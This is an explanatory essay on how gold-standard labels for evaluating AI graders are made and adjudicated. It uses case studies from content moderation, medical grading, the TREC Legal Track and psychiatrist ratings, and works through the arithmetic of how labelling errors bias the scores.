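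In a 2024 paper on rule-based rewards, a method in which a model grades answers against short written safety rules, OpenAI's researchers labelled 518 answers themselves. They then tuned the grader's prompts to match these labels. The researchers were close to the rules, but they did not compare their labels with those of ordinary raters, so the set cannot show how much their extra expertise helped.

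### Pinterest's reviewers against its experts

Content moderation offers better figures, and Google has also compared crowd labels with expert ones for advertisements. Tian and colleagues scored single reviewers, majorities of three reviewers and several models on Pinterest's gold set for adult content. Subject-matter experts, rather than the people who wrote the policy, had made the gold labels. The published table gives only differences from a single non-expert reviewer, not that reviewer's own score, but the differences are enough to estimate it.

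Suppose violations make up a share π of the gold set. If one labeller's recall is Δr points above the reviewer's, and its rate of wrongly flagging acceptable items is Δf points above, then its accuracy differs from the reviewer's by

Δaccuracy = πΔr − (1 − π)Δf

For GPT-5 with a prompt meant to balance the two kinds of error, 0.9 = 13.5π − 16.5(1 − π), so π is 0.58. The other models' figures give nearly the same value. Given π, the published changes in precision fit only if the single reviewer had a recall of about 75% and wrongly flagged about 13% of acceptable items. The other labellers' figures can then be found by addition.

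| Labeller | Accuracy | Recall | Acceptable items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-expert reviewer | 80% | 75% | 13% |
| Majority of three reviewers | 84% | 79% | 10% |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | 81% | 89% | 30% |
| GPT-5, prompt for few wrong flags | 74% | 65% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | 73% | 98% | 61% |

These estimates come from rounded numbers and could be off by a point or so. They imply that a single reviewer disagreed with the experts on one item in five, missed a quarter of the violations, and had a kappa of about 0.6. The gap is probably smaller in everyday moderation, because Pinterest deliberately fills its gold set with rare and borderline content.

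Adding reviewers closed only some of the gap. If three reviewers made mistakes independently at these rates, their majority vote would catch 84% of violations and wrongly flag less than 5% of acceptable items. The actual majority caught about 79% and wrongly flagged about 10%. Many of the reviewers' mistakes must therefore fall on the same items, perhaps because they had learned the same wrong reading of a rule. A majority vote can't correct a misreading that most of the reviewers share, so a company cannot assume that combining many cheap labels will produce one as accurate as an expert's.

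The results probably overstate the models' accuracy, because engineers had tuned both kinds of prompt on the same gold set, an advantage the human reviewers didn't have. Even so, no model was more than about a point more accurate than a single reviewer. Newer models may well do better, but a company would need the experts' labels to find out.

### Why the best system scored 52.2%

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its gpt-oss-safeguard models gives much lower scores for the test in which a model had to match the golden labels under several policies at once. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored highest, at 52.2%. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 46.3% and 43.6%, GPT-5 Thinking scored 43.2%, and the general-purpose gpt-oss models from which OpenAI built the safeguard models scored about 32%.

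Under all-or-nothing scoring, small error rates on individual policies compound. If a grader is right on each policy with probability p, and its errors under different policies are independent, it gets all k policies right with probability p^k. A score of 52.2% corresponds to 85% accuracy on each policy if there were four, as in the earlier example, but to 94% if there were ten. The Safety Reasoner's 20-point lead over the weakest model would shrink to about ten points per policy if there were four policies and about four points if there were ten. OpenAI did not disclose the number of policies, so nobody outside the company can convert the scores to per-policy accuracy.

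Errors in the golden labels also compound as the number of policies grows. If 2% of the labels were wrong, a grader that applied every policy perfectly would score about 92% with four policies and 82% with ten. OpenAI also did not disclose who made the golden labels, so the test provides no evidence about how authors differ from other experts.

On two older moderation datasets, where OpenAI reported F1 instead of the all-or-nothing score, the same systems mostly scored around 80%. The results are not directly comparable because the data and the measure both differ, but the contrast is consistent with the all-or-nothing score being stricter, since a single mistake fails the whole item. The stricter score is still right for some purposes, such as training that rewards a reply only when it satisfies a whole guideline, where one misjudged clause is enough to produce the wrong reward.

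### Where CoPE's labels came from

A high score against a reference also means little unless one knows who made the reference. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to label content under any policy it is given. On their own hate-speech test, the model reached an F1 of 91%, against 87% for the much larger GPT-4o. Experienced policy writers ran the project, but they did not label most of the test items themselves.

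The team wrote a policy and had Claude 3 Opus, a language model, reword it without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, then labelled the same content under both wordings. The team kept matching labels without review, and a person resolved each disagreement by choosing the label that better matched the original wording. The team then clarified the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. People corrected the remaining discrepancies.

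This is a sensible way to find ambiguous wording, and it saved the team from labelling most items by hand. But if SafetyKit made the same mistake under both wordings, the labels matched and nobody checked them. Chakrabarti and colleagues define a clear policy as one that independent readers apply in the same way, but their procedure measured whether one tool gave the same labels under both wordings. The policy's authors could have labelled a random sample of the matching items to estimate how many mistakes they had missed.

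The comparison with GPT-4o is hard to interpret for the same reason. CoPE was trained on labels from this process, which probably helped it on test labels from the same process. GPT-4o may also have had some advantage because it is related to the model inside SafetyKit. On Ethos, a hate-speech dataset that other researchers labelled, the two models tied at 84%.

### Agreement without reading the guideline

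A grader's agreement with the guideline authors doesn't show that it follows the guideline, even if their labels are perfect. Most guidelines largely match common sense, so a grader that ignores the guideline and applies its own standard for a bad reply could still agree with the authors on most items. One can test for this by changing the guideline and checking whether the grader's verdicts change with it.

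Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark in which clinicians wrote the criteria for a good reply. They had a language model reverse one criterion per conversation and inspected the results by hand. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then graded the same reply under the original and reversed criteria. It changed its verdict as expected in only 16.8% of cases when the replies came from one model, and in 32.2% when they came from another. In most of the remaining cases, it judged that the reply failed both criteria.

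Some of those double failures may have been correct. A reply that never mentions antibiotics fails both a criterion that it should recommend them and one that it should advise against them. A second experiment largely avoids this problem. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had a model write two replies, one meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The grader told them apart correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs and reversed them in 17.8%. In the rest, it gave both replies the same verdict.

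Qwen2.5-7B is far weaker than the models that companies now use as graders, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The method is still useful for checking any grader that has scored well on a gold set. For example, a grader that fails every reply agrees well with a set made up mostly of violations, but if the guideline were reversed, it would still fail the replies that should now pass. For the business plan, the authors could replace the clause on flattery with one that requires unqualified praise. A grader that applies the guideline it is given should then pass the reply calling the plan brilliant and fail the honest one.

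CoPE's developers used a similar idea in training. They wrote permissive and strict versions of each policy, so that the same post had different labels under different policies. A model therefore could not do well by learning what hate speech usually looks like. OpenAI's test with several policies also makes this shortcut harder, if some items get different labels under different policies.

### Agreement among model graders

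Expert labels are expensive, so one might instead ask several model graders and treat their disagreements as a sign that the guideline is unclear. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this approach with five graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A model split each guideline into criteria, and the graders applied them to a small development set. The model then used the disputed items and the graders' explanations to rewrite the criteria on which the graders disagreed most. Han and Kim used human labels only in the evaluation.

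As a control, Han and Kim had the model rewrite an equal number of other criteria in the same way. They evaluated all versions on three existing datasets: news summaries rated by experts, medical conversations from HealthBench judged by physicians, and chatbot dialogues rated by ordinary annotators.

On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the five graders from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Rewriting other criteria had almost no effect, so the procedure had found the wording that divided the graders. But the graders' agreement with the human experts did not detectably change: Kendall's tau fell by an estimated 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

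The raters in this study worked from the original guidelines but had not written them, which weakens their labels as a reference. If a rewrite brought a criterion closer to what its author meant but further from how the raters had understood it, agreement with the raters could fall even though the grading had improved. Ruling this out would require labels from the guidelines' authors.

One would expect this result if the rewriting model settles each dispute without knowing which side the authors would take. Suppose five graders disagree about replies that mention the missing costs only in the last line. The model might add that a warning anywhere in the reply is enough. All five graders would then pass those replies, and their agreement would rise to 100% even though the authors had labelled the replies as violations.

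## How several experts' labels are turned into one

A gold set needs one label per reply, but experts who label the same reply separately often disagree. Adjudication turns their conflicting labels into a final one. The choice of adjudication procedure can change the gold label, and therefore a grader's score, even when the same experts start with the same labels.

### Five procedures

| Procedure | Who sees whose label | What goes on record |
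|---|---|---|
| Single deciding expert | Nobody else labels the item | One label |
| Majority vote | No voter sees another's label | Every vote and the winning label |
| Two labellers and an arbitrator | The two work apart; the arbitrator may see both labels | Both labels and, where they differ, the arbitrator's decision |
| Discussion until consensus | Experts label apart, then see one another's labels | The separate labels, the agreed label and ideally the reason |
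| Appeal to an authority | Those being scored see the initial label; the authority may see it too | The initial label, the appeal and the ruling |

A single expert will probably read the guideline the same way throughout, which makes the labels fairly consistent. But any mistake or odd reading ends up in the gold set, and nothing in the record shows that it is there.

A majority vote removes errors that only one voter makes. Suppose three experts each mislabel 10% of items, independently of one another, and there are only two possible labels. The majority is wrong when at least two experts are wrong, which happens on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of items. Real experts' errors overlap more than independent errors would, as they did in the votes of Pinterest's reviewers, so the benefit is usually smaller.

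Under arbitration, two experts label every item and a third, usually more senior, decides only the items on which they differ. One gold standard for CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials, used two annotators for each of 150 articles and a third to arbitrate. If the arbitrator also errs 10% of the time, arbitration is as accurate as a majority vote of three, because a third vote matters only when the other two differ. It requires fewer labels, though, since the third expert labels only the 18% of items on which the first two disagree. An arbitrator who errs only 2% of the time would lower the error rate to about 1.4%. Even a perfect arbitrator could not lower it below 1%, because the first two experts are both wrong on 1% of items and the arbitrator never sees those.

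Discussion can remove errors that most of the experts made, because one expert who noticed something the others missed can show it to them. It can also add errors if people give way to a senior or stubborn colleague. An appeal brings in someone with the authority to settle what the guideline means, but only for the labels that somebody disputes.

### Votes and discussion in eye screening

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared a majority vote with a discussion among the same three retina specialists. Each specialist, working alone, graded 1,958 photographs on a five-step scale for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The three then discussed every photograph on which they had differed until they all agreed. Krause and colleagues kept the separate grades, so they could work out what a majority vote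 would have produced.

Individual specialists had caught between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, measured against the agreed grades. Their majority vote caught 88%, and the other 12% emerged only in discussion.

The signs of this disease are easy to overlook. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs. When their majority vote differed from the grade the specialists agreed on, the most common reason was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. The next most common reason was image faults, such as specks of dust, that looked like disease. A specialist who has spotted a microaneurysm can point it out so that the others can look again.

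Discussion also revealed that some of the specialists had misread a rule. For a related condition, they had counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters (a unit of distance on the retina) as grounds for referral, although the protocol set the limit at one. If two of the three had made that mistake, a majority vote would have put it into the reference standard.

The comparison doesn't prove that the agreed grades were right, because Krause and colleagues used those grades to measure everything else. The specialists also defined the grades more precisely as they talked, so some of the 12% may be cases in which the definition changed rather than cases that someone had missed. They never reopened the photographs on which all three had agreed from the start, so any mistake they all made there remains.

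The choice of reference standard affected how much a model seemed to improve. Krause and colleagues compared an older model with a newer one using AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, AUC rose from 0.942 to 0.986 against the agreed grades, and by less against the majority vote. Sharper photographs raised the model's AUC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 against the agreed grades, but only slightly against the majority vote.

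A likely explanation is that sharper photographs helped the model find small lesions that most of the specialists had missed when working alone. Each of those finds would count as a mistake under majority-vote labels. But the team had also tuned the model on 3,737 other photographs that specialists had graded by discussion, which may have given it an advantage on a test set graded the same way.

### The TREC Legal Track

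In a US civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, and a large company may have millions to search. The US standards institute NIST hosts the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), whose Legal Track tested software for this kind of search from 2006 to 2011. *An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022) describes how the organisers used an extended role-play to help lawyers and computer scientists understand each other's work.

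From 2008, one part of the track assigned each request for documents a Topic Authority, a senior lawyer who played the attorney responsible to the court for the search. The requests left much to interpretation. One asked for documents about retail marketing "campaigns" for cigarettes without defining the word. The Topic Authority decided such questions and could consider legal strategy, such as whether a broad reading would lower the risk that the other side would complain of missing documents.

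The procedure had four steps:

1. Competing teams could question the Topic Authority for up to ten hours each. They then submitted all the documents they considered relevant.
2. The organisers drew a sample, and law students, lawyers or professional reviewers labelled it. These assessors worked from guidelines based on the Topic Authority's answers and could ask further questions.
3. Each team compared the assessors' labels with its own and appealed those it thought were wrong. In 2008 a team could appeal only if a label contradicted the Topic Authority's guidance or another label, and not because it preferred a different interpretation.
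4. The Topic Authority ruled on each appeal, and there was no second round. Any label that nobody appealed became gold.

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the sample | 13,339 documents | 49,285 documents | 25,507 emails |
| Appealed | 966 | 2,976 | 1,718 |
| Overturned on appeal | 762 (79%) | 2,652 (89%) | 656 (38%) |
| Topic Authority saw the teams' reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
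| Unappealed labels rechecked | None | None | 884 |
| Overturned on recheck | – | – | 214 (24%) |

In 2008, 950 of the 966 appeals concerned the request about cigarette campaigns. The rulings raised the F1 of every team that had taken part in the full procedure but didn't change the order of the teams. The gains ranged from 0.013 to 0.277, with the largest taking the best team from 0.43 to 0.71.

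The 2009 figures come from *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), which also examines whether the overturned labels were errors or differences of opinion. Assuming that most unappealed labels were correct, Grossman and Cormack estimated that the assessors had been right about 95% of the time. But the Topic Authorities overturned 29% of the "relevant" labels and only 3% of the "irrelevant" ones. Relevant documents are rare, so a gold set can be about 95% accurate overall and still be unreliable on the items that determine recall.

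Part of the 29% may come from one assessor, who marked 64% of a batch as relevant, compared with an average of 9% for the other batches. In *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that this assessor was looking for documents relevant to any of the seven requests instead of just one, and they discarded the batch. They found the problem through appeals, but comparing how often each assessor chose each label would also have revealed it.

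Topic Authorities can make mistakes too. Grossman, who was one in 2009, later relabelled ten items without seeing her original rulings. She stood by five of the rulings, reversed three and called two arguable. The ten were hard cases, because Cormack had already disagreed with her rulings or found them arguable.

*Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track*, by Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, explains that in 2010 the organisers hid the initial labels from the Topic Authorities and mixed appealed emails with unappealed ones. The teams also no longer gave reasons for their appeals. The share of appeals that succeeded fell to 38%.

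Cormack and colleagues suggest that, without a team's notes, a Topic Authority may sometimes have missed the decisive passage. Topic Authorities in earlier years may also have been too easily persuaded because they heard an argument for only one side. Another difference is that the 2008 and 2009 figures are for single documents, while the 2010 figures are for emails with their attachments, so a successful appeal over one attachment might not change the label of the whole email.

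When experts ask a model grader to explain a label, the explanation may help them notice a sentence they overlooked, or it may lead them to abandon a correct label. To guard against this, they can relabel the item before reading the explanation, decide again afterwards, and record both labels.

### Correcting only the disputed labels

Teams in the Legal Track had an incentive to appeal labels that counted against them. A team that made the same mistake as the assessor had no reason to object. Appeals therefore tend to remove errors that lower a team's score and leave errors that raise it.

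The same thing happens whenever experts review only the items where their labels differ from a model's, as in OpenAI's 2023 loop. In the earlier example of 200 replies, the authors and the grader agreed on 170. The authors then reread 20 of the 30 disputed replies, but none of the 170, and changed five labels to match the grader's, which raised agreement from 85% to 87.5%.

Suppose the authors draw 50 of those 170 at random, relabel them without seeing the existing labels, and find that three of the old labels were wrong. At that rate, about ten of the 170 are wrong. The grader gave the same labels, so it is wrong on those ten too. Its accuracy is therefore (175 − 10) / 200, or 82.5%. The original 85% was 2.5 points too high, and the 87.5% obtained by correcting the five disputed labels was five points too high.

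The general case is simple when there are only two possible labels. Let *a* be the share of items on which only the gold label is wrong, *b* the share on which only the grader is wrong, and *c* the share on which both are wrong. Then:

- the grader's true accuracy is 1 − b − c
- its agreement with the uncorrected gold set is 1 − a − b
- its agreement after experts correct every wrong label among the disputed items is 1 − b

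The corrected score is always too high by *c*. The uncorrected score is off by *c* − *a*, because the two kinds of gold error partly cancel out. Correcting only the disputed labels therefore makes the score less accurate whenever *a* is less than twice *c*, as in the example, where *a* is 2.5% and *c* is 5%.

Appeals can also distort comparisons between competitors. For one request in 2009, the University of Waterloo's team appealed 473 of the 497 labels that conflicted with its own and won 462 of those appeals. The University of Pittsburgh's team had 777 conflicts and appealed none. The organisers scored both teams against the corrected labels, but the corrections were concentrated on documents that Waterloo had judged correctly, and any document that only Pittsburgh had judged correctly still counted against Pittsburgh.

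Across the 2009 track, teams that appealed a larger share of their conflicts achieved more of their possible improvement, with a correlation of 0.86. This doesn't prove that appealing gave those teams an advantage because, as Hedin and colleagues note, a team that understood the Topic Authority well would both label more accurately and know which labels to appeal.

For another request, only two teams took part. One appealed none of its 2,517 conflicts. The other appealed a small share and won nearly all of those appeals, so many of the labels that nobody appealed were probably wrong too. Hedin and colleagues concluded that the scores for that request were unreliable.

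### Rechecking the labels nobody disputed

Partly because of that experience, the organisers of the 2010 track also sent 884 unappealed emails to the Topic Authorities, who overturned 24% of the labels. The organisers had deliberately included many emails on which two assessments conflicted, so the 24% isn't a general error rate.

To find such conflicts, they had the reviewers label about a tenth of the emails twice. The two labels matched on 91% of those emails, but mainly because so many emails were plainly irrelevant. Of the 502 that at least one label called relevant, both labels did so on only 253. Among the unappealed emails that the Topic Authorities rechecked, they overturned:

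- 86 of 167 on which the two labels conflicted
- 9 of 120 on which the two labels agreed
- 4 of 110 that had a single label of "irrelevant" and that no team had submitted as relevant

A few labeling errors among the emails that no team submitted can matter a great deal because that group is so large. One 2010 request asked for emails that a company could withhold on grounds such as lawyer-client privilege. Cormack and colleagues estimated that about 20,000 emails met this description. About 398,000 emails appeared in no team's submission. The Topic Authority rechecked 40 of the sampled emails from this group that assessors had labeled irrelevant, and found two that should have been labeled relevant.

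If 5% of all such emails were really relevant, there would be nearly 20,000 more relevant emails than estimated, and every team's recall would fall by about half. Two emails out of 40 are far too few to establish that rate. But the published scores don't account for this possibility, because the organisers corrected only the labels of emails that the Topic Authorities had re-examined and did not apply the error rates to the rest.

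A company that adjudicates disagreements between its experts and a model grader should therefore also adjudicate a random sample of the items on which they agree. The adjudicator should receive both kinds mixed together, without labels. The company can then estimate the error rate among the agreed items and adjust the grader's score, as in the example of the 200 replies. Correcting only the errors found in the sample would leave most of the bias.

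### When the model is right

Experts have to reopen disputed labels, because the model is sometimes right. For example, if a model's answer to a physics calculation differs from the answer key, whoever wrote the key may have dropped a minus sign.

One-sided correction is less of a problem for such calculations than for a gold set of violations. Two unrelated mistakes in a calculation rarely produce the same answer, so if the model and the human solution agree, both are probably right. A gold set of violations has only two labels, so a grader and an expert who are both wrong about an item always agree.

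Redoing a calculation can settle a dispute in physics, but rereading an item and the guideline may not settle a dispute over a label, because the wording can support either label. When it does, a model that disagrees with the experts' label hasn't found an error, and the experts need to decide what the guideline should mean.

When a grader often turns out to be right, a company may be tempted to let it correct the gold set without review. The gold set would then gradually come to match the grader's labels, and the grader's score would approach 100% whether or not those labels were correct.

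### One reply, two gold labels

Suppose the assistant praises the weak business plan for three paragraphs and ends with "Before you launch, you may want to put some figures together." Three experts label the reply separately. Two mark it acceptable because it mentions figures and because the Model Spec's haiku example allows a warm answer that points out the flaw. The third marks it as a violation.

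Under a majority vote, the gold label is "no violation". The record includes the two-to-one split but not the experts' reasons, and a grader that passes the reply is marked correct.

When the experts discuss the case, the third explains that the closing sentence reads like advice about the next step and never states that anything is missing. The other two had read the plan first and already knew it had no cost estimate, so they took the sentence as a criticism. A user who thinks the plan is finished might not read it that way. The two experts reread the reply and change their labels. The gold label is now "violation", so the same grader loses the point.

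Discussion produced the better label here because it drew attention to what the reply said. The experts should record that reason, since they could have reached the same label in a worse way. If the third expert had written the clause on flattery and persuaded the others by arguing only that criticism was always meant to come first, the label would rest on a rule that is not in the guideline. The authors would then have to add the rule and relabel any other reply in the gold set that leaves its criticism until the end.

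The other two might also have given in to a colleague with more authority. To find out, the company could ask each of them to label a similar reply alone a few weeks later. If both pass it, they probably changed their votes in the discussion without being persuaded.

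## Disagreements that adjudication does not settle

Adjudication can correct an expert's mistake, but it works less well when the guideline doesn't cover the point in dispute or when the experts want different things from the assistant. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) calls these three sources of disagreement operational failures, policy ambiguity and value pluralism.

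| Source | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Does the expert withdraw the label on a second look, without seeing anyone else's? | Correct the label |
| Gap in the guideline | Would a clearer clause bring the experts to the same label? | Amend the guideline |
| Difference of outlook | Does each expert defend the same position on other items too? | Have the guideline's authors choose, and record the objection |

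Suppose two experts disagree about each of three replies to the user with the weak business plan. One reply has a sentence in its second paragraph pointing out that the plan has no cost estimate, but an expert at the end of a long afternoon misses it and marks the reply as a violation. When the company sends the expert the same reply a week later, the expert notices the sentence and withdraws the label, so the disagreement came from an oversight.

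Another reply mentions the missing costs only in its last line. Both experts have seen the warning but disagree about whether its position matters, so rereading the reply doesn't settle the disagreement. The guideline doesn't cover this case, and neither expert has a strong preference about which rule the authors choose. Once the guideline requires serious flaws to come before praise, both experts mark the reply as a violation.

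The last reply congratulates the user on finishing the plan and offers a critique whenever they want one. One expert, a former investor in small companies, regards silence about the missing costs as flattery. The other coaches founders and thinks that adults who ask for encouragement can decide when to hear criticism. This is a difference of outlook, and they disagree in the same way about a first novel and a marathon training plan. The authors could write a clause for either view, but one of the experts would think it was wrong.

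The tests can fail. A consistent expert may have misread a rule, as the retina specialists did when they applied the wrong distance limit, so the expert has to defend the position after rereading the rule. Gaps in the guideline are also hard to separate from differences of outlook. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* points out that clarifying a guideline often means making a choice about values. One way to tell the two apart is to ask each expert to draft the missing clause. If two experts draft opposing clauses and neither will accept the other's, the problem is more than unclear wording.

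### How often the cause is a slip

Low agreement does not reveal which of the three is at work. *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) illustrates this with a game. Eleven people, mostly lawyers and judges, looked at 25 letter T's and picked out those that were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. Height and width always differed by more than 5%. The players gave nine different answers, and some pairs agreed on only 12% of the T's. Two players marked none of the T's, so they agreed with each other perfectly, but they were right about only 64% of the letters. Nobody could have worked out from the agreement figures that every letter had a correct answer.

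Grossman and Cormack wanted to know whether disputes over legal documents were similar. They took documents from the 2009 Legal Track on which a Topic Authority had overturned the first assessor's label on appeal. For each of the seven requests, they selected up to 50 documents changed to relevant and up to 50 changed to irrelevant, about 620 in all. One of them read each document against the request and the written guidelines, and judged it clearly relevant, clearly irrelevant or arguable. They had expected most to be arguable.

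| Topic Authority's ruling | Ruling clearly right | Arguable | Ruling clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to relevant | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Changed to irrelevant | 89% | 3% | 8% |

By one count, nearly 90% of the disputes were plain errors by the first assessor, and about 5% were arguable. In most of the rest, the Topic Authority had made the error.

Some of Grossman and Cormack's examples are hard to dispute. One request asked for documents about fantasy football, and a contract attorney marked as irrelevant an email asking a colleague for $80 in fantasy football dues. Another request was about destroying documents, and an email from someone who would be "shredding 'till 11am" was marked irrelevant. Grossman and Cormack considered this equally clear, but "shredding" is also slang for snowboarding, so a few of their clear cases may have been arguable.

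One email judged arguable teased someone about watching "that manly Monday night Football". The guidelines excluded jokes about football unless they referred to a specific player, team or game, and it is debatable whether this one did. One more sentence in the guidelines would have settled it.

Grossman and Cormack both had ties to the track, as they acknowledge. Grossman had been the Topic Authority for one of the requests, and Cormack judged the sample for that request. Cormack had also competed in the track for the University of Waterloo, whose team won hundreds of the appeals. They describe hiding earlier labels only for the ten documents that Grossman later relabelled. A judge who knows that an appeal succeeded may find it harder to see a case for the overturned label.

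The sample also favoured plain errors. Teams had reason to appeal the labels they expected to overturn. Grossman and Cormack also left out the roughly 320 appeals that failed, where the right label may have been less clear. The first assessors were law students and contract attorneys, each working through a large batch. Experts labelling a small gold set with care would probably make fewer slips, so gaps and differences of outlook would account for a larger share of their disagreements.

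The mix of causes also depends on the question the grader has to answer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an audit of public benchmark items where two model graders had both contradicted the published label. The items came from HaluEval, where the grader decides whether a given text supports an answer, and from RewardBench and JudgeBench, where it decides which of two answers is better.

| Benchmark | Items audited | Published label right | Graders right | No decisive answer |
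|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 26 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| RewardBench | 14 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| JudgeBench | 15 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

On HaluEval, where anyone can check the answer against the text, almost all of the disputes came from wrong labels. On JudgeBench, two-thirds of the disputes had no decisive answer, most often because both answers were acceptable. The numbers are small, and one of the paper's authors acted as adjudicator. Still, replacing 28 of 240 HaluEval labels reversed the order of the graders on a score based on their stated probabilities.

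### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examines a question on which experts disagree more deeply. The team wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and collected 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists rated every response on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. They used a shared rubric that described each score, and had spent 90 minutes discussing it and comparing practice ratings.

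Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. The rest comes from differences between raters and from random error. The ICC is 1 if the raters always give the same score, and close to 0 if the scores depend little on the response. Values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor.

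| Factor | ICC | Mean, psychiatrist A | Mean, psychiatrist B | Mean, psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
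| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC, but only to between 0.22 and 0.56. Averaging also hides the raters' individual judgments. If one psychiatrist gives a response 2 for boundaries and another gives it 4, the average is 3, a score that neither of them thinks is right.

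The ICC makes the disagreement look larger than the scores do. Most ratings were near 4, and when responses are fairly similar in quality, raters have little real variation to agree about. The scores for a response typically differed from their average by about half a point, which is close to the average difference for two 4s and a 3 (0.44).

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that agreement was worst on the most dangerous subjects. The average deviation was 0.602 for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm, against 0.461 for ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is probably real (95% interval 0.024 to 0.256) but small on a five-point scale. It is still worrying, since one might have hoped for better agreement where a bad response could lead to a death.

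### What the psychiatrists said

After the rating, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, and generally passed responses that avoided active harm. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and thought a safe but cold response could drive people away. Psychiatrist C stressed that a response might suit one cultural community and be wrong for another.

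The disagreement was sharpest over boundaries, meaning how clearly a response explained the limits of an AI. C gave high marks only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Of the 170 responses that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2, a pattern too regular to come from random slips.

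A gap in the rubric may still explain part of this disagreement. A score of 2 was for responses that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a score of 4 was for those that clearly state the AI's role and recommend professional care when needed. A response that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. C seems to have scored such responses on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral. A better rubric would rank the two, but judging by the interviews, A and C would disagree about the ranking.

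The harm scores fit the explanation less well. C gave the highest scores for both severity and likelihood of harm, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as C seeing the most danger, consistent with C's strictness elsewhere. But in their printed rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If C used the scale as printed, C saw less harm in the responses than the other two psychiatrists did. C could consistently judge a response harmless but inadequate, but Jafari and colleagues do not attribute that view to C.

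Jafari and colleagues present their result as an existence proof, and three raters are enough to show that qualified experts can disagree this much after training on a shared rubric. But a sample this small can't show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists. Because only one person held each outlook, the study also can't distinguish a school of thought from one person's habits. Each psychiatrist rated each response once, so nobody knows how often they would have rated the same response differently a second time. The interviews came after the ratings, so some of the reasons the psychiatrists gave may be explanations they arrived at later.

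### Whether an author's ruling would help

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication could resolve such disagreements. Their psychiatrists had already discussed the rubric, and longer discussion might only have produced conformity. There may also be no correct answer to find. As psychiatrist B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Adjudication would also require someone to give up a reasonable clinical philosophy.

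This argument is strong when a company asks psychiatrists for their own professional judgement, but weaker when it asks them whether responses follow its guideline. The guideline's author could rule that every response about mental health must say that it comes from an AI. C would not have to persuade A that this is good practice, because both could check for the sentence and record the same label. The company could test whether the ruling had worked by having A and C label new responses separately. If C still marked down responses that contained the required sentence, C would be applying a personal standard.

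The ruling would settle the label but not whether the rule is good for patients, so the pluralist objection would remain. Jafari and colleagues warn that strict boundaries may put off people who have no other support, while loose ones may leave users confused about what the AI is. If the gold set contained only the labels that followed from the ruling, readers would not learn that one psychiatrist had found 92% of the responses inadequate on this point. Keeping each expert's original ratings, as Plank urges, would preserve that information. Jafari and colleagues also suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, so that anyone using the ratings knows which approach each expert took.

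A ruling also would not settle questions of fact, such as whether a reassuring response that feels supportive now might delay treatment for years, as psychiatrist A worried. The answer depends on the user, and B observed that each rater might be imagining a different person. The guideline author could at least specify which user to imagine.

### Asking a narrower question

Two psychiatrists agreed much better in a study that asked a more specific question. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduces Safe-Psych, a benchmark built from 1,048 anonymised notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. The two psychiatrists separately decided whether each note contained enough information to support a diagnosis, and agreed on 90.4%. A senior psychiatrist decided the rest without knowing who had given which label.

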